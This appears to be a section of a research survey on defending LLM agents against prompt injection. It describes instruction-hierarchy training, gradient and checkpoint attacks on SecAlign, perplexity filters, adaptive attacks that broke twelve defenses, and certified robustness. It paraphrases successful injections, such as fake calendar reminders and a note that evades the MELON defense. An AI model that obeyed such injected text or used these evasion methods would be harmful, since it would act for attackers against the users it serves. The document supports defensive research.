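Each task consists of a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction may be as simple as including the word "kiwi" in every reply. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong party, not that it lacked the skill. The program also has to grade correctly whatever the attacker writes. They excluded jailbreaks because no short program can reliably tell whether an answer is harmful.

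*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* also uses code, but to write the answers. Each example contains two instructions for processing a text, and running a Python version of each instruction produces one of the two responses in a preference pair.

The attacker in IH-Challenge is a model without safety guardrails. It proposes a message for the empty slot, receives a pass or fail result for the current version of the defending model, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The defending model then trains on the final message. The attacker never trains, but its attacks get harder because it has to beat a defending model that is improving.

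Security figures for a hierarchy mean little without measures of needless refusal and helpfulness, because a model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password described in the instructions as not confidential, and counted refusals as failures. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0% to 83.1% and the helpfulness score from 77.3% to 61.3%.

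The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of agents, which includes injections that try to make the agent send malicious emails, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100%. But that test uses fixed attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes injections in tool output, the model improved only from 88% to 91%. Users may also like the new model slightly less, since its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

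Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type.

| Model | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After IH-Challenge training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on the output | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

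This is better evidence than a perfect score on a fixed test, because the attackers could adapt and tried harder against the trained model. But they attacked models doing IH-Challenge tasks, such as guarding a PIN, not agents with tools. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the defended one, and the attacker's success rate kept rising. People or language models wrote the attacks behind all of these results, so the results aren't direct evidence about optimized tokens or pixels.

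### Attacks that use the weights

Pandya and colleagues left OpenAI's hierarchy out of their experiments because its implementation is closed. They attacked StruQ and SecAlign, whose defended models anyone can download. SecAlign had looked especially strong because GCG attacks against it had success rates near zero.

They first checked whether GCG was a strong enough attack to test the defense. On 50 examples, they compared choosing token swaps with the gradient to choosing them at random, using the same number of steps and candidates. Averaged over several runs, the gradient made no difference, which matches what Hofer and colleagues found on agents. GCG could therefore have failed against SecAlign more because it searched poorly than because the defense was strong.

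Their own attack, ASTRA, steers the model's attention first and its output second. The attacker's text still contains a readable command, "Print exactly 'Hacked!'", surrounded by tokens that the search can change. For a single attention head (one of the many parallel units that carry out attention), the loss is

AttLoss = 1 − Σ<sub>j∈J</sub> A[n][j],

where A[n][j] is the share of attention that the last token n gives to token j, and J contains the positions of the command. The loss is zero when the head attends to the command and nothing else. Pandya and colleagues reason that a model that sees only the attacker's command has no other instruction to prefer. A hierarchy can't help if one side of the conflict has effectively disappeared.

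A typical model has more than a thousand attention heads, and many of them have little effect on the output. ASTRA therefore weights each head by how strongly small changes in its attention affect the probability of the target word, and ignores the 75% with the lowest weights. It minimizes this loss for 350 steps, then runs ordinary GCG for another 150.

With 20 free tokens, ASTRA broke SecAlign in 75% of cases on Mistral-7B and 20% on Llama-3-8B. With 35 tokens, the rates rose to 82.5% and 72.5%. The paper's abstract gives "up to 70%", which understates these results. The extra tokens also helped ordinary GCG, which reached 70% on Mistral and 45% on Llama, so part of SecAlign's apparent strength came from the low token limit in its original evaluation. Against StruQ, GCG and ASTRA together broke 38 of 40 cases on Mistral and 31 of 40 on Llama.

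Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, found another way to help the search, called Checkpoint-GCG. Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. The attack begins with the undefended model, where GCG easily finds a working suffix. It then starts from that suffix at the next checkpoint, repairs it if it no longer works, and repeats the process until it reaches the finished model. Each repair tends to be small because consecutive checkpoints are very similar.

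On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, this raised the success rate from 6% to 88%. Computing time alone doesn't explain the difference, because ordinary GCG reached only 12% with the same number of steps. On Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 18% to 96%.

Real attackers rarely have a developer's checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues present the method mainly as a test for developers to run before release. They also tried two ways to attack without those checkpoints. In the first, they blended the weights of the original and defended models in different proportions to make 51 artificial checkpoints. In the second, they optimized one suffix on a SecAlign model whose checkpoints they had and used it unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

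| Attack | What the attacker needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights of the defended Llama-3-8B and the full prompt | 6% |
| ASTRA, 35 tokens | The same | 72.5% |
| Checkpoint-GCG | The same, plus checkpoints from the defensive training | 88% |
| Checkpoint-GCG with blended weights | Weights of the defended and original models, and the full prompt | 90% |
| Suffix carried over to Meta-SecAlign-8B | Checkpoints of a similar model, and the ability to send text to the target | 63.9% |

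ASTRA was tested on only 40 cases and the blended weights on only 20, so the order of the middle rows means little. The last row is the most worrying for users of defended open models, because an attacker could repeat SecAlign's public training procedure on a related model and save the checkpoints. The suffix worked because both models belonged to the Llama family and had similar defenses. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

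None of these attacks hijacked an agent. In the main tests, they only had to make the model begin its reply with "Hacked". They show that the models had not reliably learned to ignore instructions in data, but the success rates would probably be lower if the attacks had to produce a precise tool call.

### An attack with no instruction in it

These are all hybrid attacks, so the model still receives a plain command that its training should have taught it to ignore. A small follow-up experiment suggests that recognizing the command is not the main difficulty. Yang and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B further on 30 examples, then ran Checkpoint-GCG on 20 others. Training on the readable command alone lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 95%, while training on the command with Checkpoint-GCG's meaningless suffixes lowered it to 50%. The suffixes also gradually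 moved the final model's attention from the user's prompt to the injected text, much as ASTRA is designed to do.

Optimized pixels may be even harder for a hierarchy to stop, because they need no command. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, an image without instructions rules out no responses, so the rule correctly leaves the user's request in force. But the pixels interfere with the computation that applies the rule. Hierarchy training shows a model conflicts between sentences, which doesn't obviously prepare it for a pattern that directly raises the probability of a malicious tool call. This is an inference from how the training and the attacks work, not an experimental result.

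Teaching a model whom to obey might also help it resist meaningless patches. AIR marks every token of untrusted data, and the same could be done for images. A model that had learned to give marked tokens less influence over its actions might resist a patch without recognizing anything in it. GCG's low success rates against AIR would fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that had only become better at ignoring the readable command. Some patches may also act as instructions inside the model, even if people can't read them. Bailey and colleagues noticed legible text in some of their images, and a model trained to follow a hierarchy might be able to discount such a message.

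In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B against an attack that repeatedly rewrites a readable instruction and prints it on an image, making up to 1,600 attempts.

| Attacker's goal | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Steal private information | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger a malicious tool call | 96% | 77% |
| Hijack an OpenClaw agent | 80% | 92% |

Meta-SecAlign's training on text therefore gave little protection once the instruction was in a picture. SecPO, which also trains only on text, reduced all three rates to 0%, so protection can carry over to text in images. None of the papers on these defenses reports testing a hierarchy-trained vision model against optimized pixels. Chen and colleagues have released both the defended and undefended versions of Qwen3.6-27B, which could be used for such a test.

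Even a perfect hierarchy would not help against some pixel attacks, because they contain no stranger's order for it to overrule. When Seip and Hein altered a product photo so that shopping agents preferred it, the agents were still following the user's instruction to choose a product. The same is true of readable attacks that supply false facts, such as Choi and colleagues' forged records.

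## Can a filter recognize the attack before the agent reads it?

A filter checks each email, web page or tool result before the agent reads it, and blocks or cleans whatever looks like an attack. It doesn't change the model's weights, so developers can add one to any agent, including one that runs on a closed model. But a filter has to detect a property that distinguishes attacks from harmless content, and readable instructions and optimized strings don't share an obvious one.

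### Measuring how strange a text is

Optimized strings are improbable as language, so they tend to have a high perplexity. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a gibberish string has one of 5,000. Side by side, they are easy to tell apart. But the attacker plants the string in a longer document, and the logarithm of perplexity is an average over every token. If 20 of the document's 400 tokens are gibberish, then with natural logarithms

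log PPL = (380/400) log 20 + (20/400) log 5,000 ≈ 3.27,

which is a perplexity of about 26. Plenty of harmless documents score higher. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes the same dilution in a jailbreak, where a suffix of about 25 tokens follows a template of about 500.

A filter can recover the signal by scoring short windows and keeping the highest score. With consecutive windows of ten tokens, a 20-token string fills at least one window wherever it starts, and that window scores about 5,000. A five-token string fills at most half a window, so the score is at most √(20 × 5,000), or about 316.

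A windowed filter raises more false alarms than one that averages over a whole document. An encryption key, a tracking link or a row of serial numbers is also a short run of unpredictable tokens, and a single one can trigger the alarm when it isn't diluted by the surrounding text. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because tools return a lot of such text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter on Google's Gemini acting as an agent. The filter worked very well on unreadable injections and poorly on readable ones, and it raised false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

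The first results, from 2023, looked better. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, initially reported that nearly 90% of queries with adversarial suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000. After trying a wider range of normal prompts, they concluded that false positives were a significant problem. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that at most 1% of GCG jailbreaks got past a whole-text filter and none got past one with ten-token windows. The whole-text filter probably did well because the harmful requests were short, so the suffix made up much of each prompt. But the windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary requests on average, and 16% on the worst of the five models.

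### Optimized attacks that read like text

An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can optimize against it. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding a perplexity term to the attack's loss:

L = (1 − α) L<sub>target</sub> + α L<sub>ppl</sub>.

With α = 0.1, nearly all the strings got past the whole-text filter and about 20% got past the windowed one. But at that setting, the jailbreak was about as ineffective as sending the harmful request with no suffix. GCG could not find strings that were both fluent and effective.

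That limit came from the optimizer, not from fluent strings themselves. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), an adaptive attack pushed perplexity well below that of natural prompts. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) have a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG, and a filter with a threshold of 1,000 misses them. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports a perplexity of about 128 for its optimized injections, 99 for injections by human experts and 17,464 for GCG. These figures come from different scoring models, so they are comparable only within each paper. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) also criticizes this weakness of perplexity.

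Chen and colleagues leave gradient attacks out of their main threat model because perplexity classifiers can easily catch unreadable strings. That is reasonable for plain GCG, but not for these fluent attacks, which also use optimization. A fluent suffix doesn't necessarily state the attacker's request, so a detector that looks for malicious instructions could miss it too.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, instead track entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Their detector learns the normal range from the system prompt, then keeps a running total of how far the entropy of the user's text exceeds it. A lasting rise accumulates until it triggers the alarm, while an isolated spike fades from the total, so a single odd word or key should cause fewer false alarms. But when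 an agent reads a document that switches from prose to a long table, entropy might show a lasting rise without any attack.

None of this helps much with readable injections. Pratap and colleagues ran 3,000 readable jailbreak records through a perplexity filter, and it flagged none of them. *ToolTweak* (2025) tests attacks that rewrite a tool's description so that agents choose that tool. The manipulated descriptions had *lower* average perplexity than the human-written originals, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. The manipulated descriptions were also much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. An attacker who knew about a filter that used both could presumably write shorter descriptions.

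### Judging what a text asks for

A filter has to assess the meaning of text to catch readable injections. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. Others query a general language model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, PromptArmor, in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*. It asks a model to answer yes or no to whether the data contains a prompt injection. They list misjudgments by these models among six root causes of defense failures. An attack they designed to exploit such misjudgments raised the success rate nearly fivefold against some defenses.

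More accurate models would solve only part of this problem, because the document alone often doesn't show whether a request is an attack. A request to pay an attached bill by Friday is part of the job if the user asked the agent to handle the bills, but it may be an attack if the user asked for a summary. Some agents also have to follow configuration files, as Wang and colleagues note, and a filter strict enough to block every request in outside text would make them useless. Task-aligned injections, such as a planning note with the wrong time for a workshop, look just like the material the user sent the agent to find.

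### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Most developers tested these defenses on fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defenses with attacks that adapt to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four kinds of attacker. The first was GCG. The second was a language model that proposed a text and revised it over five rounds in response to scores, while reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights to favor high-scoring texts. The third was the genetic search over readable injections, with up to 800 queries per case. Against the filters, this search also used the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in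 an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, who could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

| Defense | What it does | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Search | 95% |
| RPO (for jailbreaks) | Adds an optimized defensive prompt | Reinforcement learning; GCG | 98%; 96% |
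| Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the input | Search | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the input with a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
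| MELON | Runs the agent a second time | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the document, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The winning attack kept the format of the original task but redefined its terms, so that the model classified spam when the user had asked about sentiment. MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless one, to summarize the tool results, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. The search found an injection that told automated systems to disregard its instructions if they were only summarizing.

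The filters reveal a trade-off between security and usefulness. The first three columns below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo.

| Filter | User tasks completed, no attack | Static attack | Search attack | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
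| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of the user's tasks. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it stopped almost no attacks. Protect AI seems to make GPT-5 Mini less secure, but its figures leave out cases in which the filter deleted the secret that the attacker wanted, so they aren't fully comparable with the others.

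Several of the successful injections targeted the calendar agent, with the same question about the networking event and the same greeting to a stranger. One that got past the Protect AI filter was written as the user's own reminder to send the event coordinator a quick message once the assistant had found the guest list. Another, which got past PromptGuard, was a note saying that the guest list was provisional and that a registration bot would email the final version to anyone who wrote to it. Both sound like something an event organizer might write, so a filter that blocked them would have to block many harmless notes too.

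On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one human attacker succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison gives the humans an advantage, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The team ran GCG, a gradient attack, only against RPO, where it did about as well as reinforcement learning, and never against the four filters. RPO protects chatbots from jailbreaks, so that result is weak evidence about agents. The team considers gradient attacks on text too unreliable to recommend, although in earlier research on image classifiers, simple gradient algorithms broke defenses far more effectively than people could. The study therefore provides strong evidence that filters fail against readable injections, but almost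 none about how they handle meaningless strings.

### Listing the instructions a model intends to follow

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack on the same defense in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*. They argue that detectors raise false alarms because they look for text that resembles an instruction, such as a professor's email about how to submit homework, even if the model isn't going to act on it. Their system, IntentGuard, lets the agent read everything and then checks which instructions it plans to follow.

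IntentGuard works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It writes the opening words of that reasoning so that the model continues by listing the instructions it is going to follow. When the model is about to finish, IntentGuard inserts another sentence that makes the model revise the list. The prompt also contains an example in which an injection changes a model's plan halfway through and the malicious instruction appears in the final list. This teaches the model to write down such changes.

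IntentGuard next traces each instruction to its source. It slides a window half as long as the instruction across the input and compares the words in the window with those in the instruction. If at least 70% match by its measure, it treats that window as part of the source. When the source overlaps with untrusted data, IntentGuard either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again.

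These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo:

| Attack | No defense | PromptArmor | IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 46.8% | 25.9% | 4.3% |
| Beam search over strings | 48.2% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| GCG | 62.4% | 27.8% | 3.9% |
| PAIR, readable and adaptive | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |

PromptArmor, a detector that judges meaning, more than halved GCG's success but hardly affected PAIR, the readable attack. IntentGuard greatly reduced the success of both, with no false alarms on harmless tasks. Kang and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defense, for example by having GCG target misleading reasoning as well as the tool call.

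The weak point is that the model may carry out instructions it hasn't listed. Under the PAIR attack, the model carried out 10.9% of all the instructions in the test without having listed them. Kang and colleagues present this as a small share, but the model carried out only 30.2% of the instructions in total, including the user's own, so more than a third of those it carried out were missing from the list. A stronger search could specifically target instructions that the model will follow without listing.

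IntentGuard's tracing step also depends on matching words. If an optimized image patch made a model list a malicious command, IntentGuard would find no matching passage in the text and would let the command through, because it treats an instruction with no untrusted source as legitimate. A command rewritten entirely as gibberish might also get through, because the model's plain-English version would share few words with it. Kang and colleagues suggest tracing instructions to input tokens instead of text, which would extend the method to images, but they have not built this.

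### Filters for images

Text recognition software can turn a command written on an image back into text, which any of these detectors can then check. The software would extract nothing useful from an optimized patch with no letters in it. Compression and resizing should disrupt many of these patches by discarding the fine differences between neighboring pixels that they depend on, but a command written in reasonably large letters would stay legible.

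No direct test on agents supports this contrast, and the related evidence is mixed. A mild alteration might break patches as fragile as those in *AgentHijack*, but probably not the sturdier ones that Bailey and colleagues optimized to work at any position. An attacker who knows which compression or resizing step the agent uses can include it in the optimization. Jain and colleagues recount a similar history in earlier work on image classifiers, where cleaning an image before classification often only stalled the attacker's optimizer, and attackers with full access overcame it by changing their procedure.

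Resizing can also reveal a command hidden in the full-size image, so a filter should inspect the exact pixels the model will receive, after all other processing.

### Turning text into a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes Pictionary, a defense that converts every tool result into an image of black text on a white background and gives the model the image instead of the text. The system message and the user's request remain text. Pictionary doesn't try to recognize attacks, so it can't raise a false alarm.

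It works because models are less inclined to obey instructions in images. Zhang and colleagues gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image, such as "reply HELLO" and "reply GOODBYE". The models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text, although they followed nearly all the image instructions when there was no conflict. This is probably because developers train models to follow instructions using written examples, while images mostly appear in training as things to describe. Instruction training raised the success rate of text injections on Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised that of image injections only from 0% to 4.8%.

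Rendering text as an image therefore makes the agent much less likely to obey an instruction, though the agent can still read it. Rendering should also disrupt attacks that depend on exact characters or tokens. Invisible Unicode characters normally don't show up in the image, and the tokens that GCG selected never reach the model. The attacker can't fine-tune the pixels either, because the renderer draws them. But Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker without access to the weights, so their results don't cover GCG. Rendering also doesn't protect against false facts. If a page gives the wrong time for a workshop, the image will show the same wrong time, and the agent still needs to read it.

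In their hardest test, on AgentDojo's Banking tasks, Zhang and colleagues combined automated attacks with the results of 144 hours of work by seven human experts. Chen and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 come from the half of this test run without a defense.

| Model | Tool results as text | Tool results as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
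| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 became more secure than an undefended Opus 4.7, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite barely improved. The percentages for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are consistent with a set of 42 cases. If so, each model improved by one case. Some of the weaker models benefited most, but it is hard to predict how much another model would benefit.

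Pictionary also compared well with filters that work on text. In another set of tests, based on documents from the user, three injections that an automated attacker discovered succeeded in 82.1% of cases on an undefended GPT-5.4 mini. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, lowered this to 32.1%, and Pictionary's rendering lowered it to 3.6%. These injections were not optimized separately against each defense, so the 31.0% in the pooled test is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do.

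The agent may lose some accuracy. In customer-service tasks, success fell by about 1 to 2 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, success stayed the same for Kimi K2.6 but fell from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini. Code edits have to match the original exactly, so misreading one character can ruin a correct repair. Text such as code and identifiers, which causes false alarms in a perplexity filter, is also what models are most likely to misread in a picture.

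In a follow-up study, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the protection depends on what the attacker asks for. They planted commands in documents that six models used to answer questions. On the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, a command to add a marker after the answer succeeded 73.8% of the time as text and 5.0% as an image. A command to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase succeeded 98.7% of the time as text and 78.0% as an image. The other five models almost never followed the replacement command in an image.

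The protection also depends on details that a developer might choose for other reasons. Enlarging the font from 20 to 32 or widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels each raised the success rate of the replacement command on Qwen by more than 25 percentage points. A coarser image gave more protection but made the model worse at answering the user's question. When the attacker could try eight versions of a command, the advantage of images remained for GPT-5-nano but largely disappeared for Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at least for commands that add a marker or change the format.

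Models could often transcribe a command that they didn't carry out, so poor legibility is not the main reason the attacks failed. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen text transcripts of the same pages, it executed the commands far more often. A developer who adds text recognition to a rendering defense should therefore send the transcript to the filter but not to the agent.

Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, as it is for agents that work from screenshots. Training models for such agents may also weaken the defense for other agents. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions rendered as images, and the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They expect the same effect from training models to operate graphical interfaces.

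## What do robustness certificates prove, and against which attacks?

Researchers tested the filters and training methods described so far by attacking them, and several looked strong until someone searched harder for an attack that worked. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated perturbation budget, including attacks not yet invented, can change a system's decision. It proves nothing about attacks that exceed the budget, so its value to an agent depends on whether a hijacker can succeed within it.

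### Adding noise to an image

The best-known certificate for images comes from randomized smoothing, whose exact guarantee Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out. The method starts with any classifier f, such as a network that labels photos. It adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value of an image x, runs f on many noisy copies, and takes the most common answer. This vote defines a new classifier,

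g(x) = arg max<sub>c</sub> P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where σ is the strength of the noise. Suppose there are two possible answers and f gives the winning one with probability p, which is above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p).

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

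The guarantee holds because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so most noisy copies of the altered image could equally well have come from the original. Cohen and colleagues showed that a given change does the most harm to a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even that classifier gives the winning answer on more than half of the noisy copies until the change reaches R. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

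With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues let each of the 1,050,000 color values in a patch change by up to 0.1255, so the patch could move the image by up to

0.1255 × √1,050,000 ≈ 129.

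That is about 110 times the certified radius. Even an invisible patch that changed every value by one level out of 255 would move the image by a distance of about 4.

Neither more votes nor more noise can extend the certified radius to 129. The defender has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, the defender could say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. With p = 0.99, certifying a distance of 129 would require a σ of about 55, and that much noise would completely hide the picture.

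Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise because neighboring pixels carry overlapping information. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot has about 41 times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 images common in this research. If the tolerable noise grew with the square root of the pixel count, the certified radius would be about six times as large, which is still far too small for the patch. Small print on a screen would probably become illegible well before the noise reached that level.

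Smoothing lowers accuracy even when the certified distance is small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of photos at a distance of 0.5 and 12% at a distance of 3. The classifier's accuracy on unattacked photos was 67% with the noise level used for the first distance and 44% with the level used for the second.

### Covering up a patch

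An attacker who controls one picture on a page can change many pixels, but only in one place. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides a certificate against this kind of attack. The attacker may set the pixels inside one square to any values and put the square anywhere in the image. The defender only has to assume a maximum size for the square.

PatchCleanser uses a set of masks, blank rectangles placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The classifier labels the image once under each mask, and if all the labels agree, the defense returns that label. On an attacked photo of a dog, most masks might leave the patch visible and produce the label "cat", while the one that hides the patch produces "dog", so a majority vote would return "cat".

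The defense therefore checks each minority label by adding a second round of masks to the mask that produced it. If the first mask hid the patch, the second masks cover only unaltered pixels, and the label should stay "dog". If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks hides it and the label changes, so the defense discards that minority label. It returns the majority label only if it has discarded every minority label.

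This procedure is guaranteed to return the right label for any photo that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks, which one can check on the clean photo. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet photos against patches covering up to 2% of the image, and accuracy without an attack was 83.9%. The 62.1% is the share certified in a labeled test set, not a guarantee for any particular new photo.

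The budget restricts where the attacker can write but allows any content there, so the guarantee covers optimized pixels and a plainly written command equally well, provided that either fits inside the square. Such a guarantee could be useful for agents, but the patch in *AgentHijack* covered about a sixth of the screen, roughly eight times the 2% in that test. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to classifiers that name several objects in one picture, also notes that larger patches need larger masks.

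The other obstacle is that masks can hide details an agent needs. A dog is still recognizable with parts of the photo missing, but an agent can't find a button under a mask. If an agent is choosing among five products and a mask hides the best one, the right answer changes even without an attack. The labels under different masks would then often disagree on clean screenshots, so the certificate would rarely apply. Both defenses also certify classifiers with a fixed list of labels, whereas an agent writes commands.

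### Scrambling and erasing text

Certificates for text usually count edits, because a token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to jailbreaks. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which responses are jailbreaks, and the defense returns a response that agrees with the majority.

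It relies on the fragility of meaningless suffixes. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it fails whenever k or more of its characters change. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and suffix, one can calculate α, the probability that the attack fails on a single copy. The whole defense then succeeds with probability

DSP = Σ<sub>t=⌈N/2⌉</sub><sup>N</sup> C(N, t) α<sup>t</sup>(1 − α)<sup>N−t</sup>,

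where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. With α = 0.2, it is only 3.3%. Voting makes a usually successful defense more reliable and a usually unsuccessful one almost useless.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues' p comes from measurements on the input the system has received, but this guarantee depends on the attack suffix being k-unstable, which a defender can't check for an attack nobody has seen.

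Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on known attacks and found that it rarely held. When they changed k characters of GCG suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attack success rate declined gradually, as 0.292e<sup>−0.376k</sup> + 0.013. It fell below 5% at six characters but leveled off at about 1.3%. They replace the strict assumption with a looser one, under which an attack with k or more changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. The looser assumption fits the data better, but they estimate ε from existing attacks and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense, so the result is closer to a forecast than to a proof.

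In practice, SmoothLLM worked well against meaningless suffixes. It reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%, and a version of GCG that Robey and colleagues adapted to the defense did no better. It reduced the success rate of PAIR, a readable attack, by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Random edits would cause more trouble for agents than for chatbots, since agents handle exact strings. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a 20-character account number is unchanged in about 12% of copies.

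Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a stronger guarantee with Erase-and-Check. It needs a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The simplest version runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the defense rejects the prompt. For harmful prompts P and every suffix a of at most d tokens,

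E[erase-and-check(P + a)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)],

where both functions equal 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over the prompts.

The proof works because one of the versions the filter checks is the original harmful prompt. If the attacker added 12 tokens, it is the version with 12 tokens erased. This holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it, so certifying the defense only requires measuring the filter on ordinary harmful prompts. Llama 2 recognized 92% of them, and a small trained classifier recognized all 120 in its test set. When set to check for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of safe prompts.

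The amount of checking rises quickly when the added tokens can be anywhere in the text. For one block of up to d tokens in a text of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows in proportion to nd. For b such blocks it grows as (nd)<sup>b</sup>, and for up to d tokens scattered individually, as n<sup>d</sup>. With the small classifier, checking a prompt for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds and checking for six took 28 seconds.

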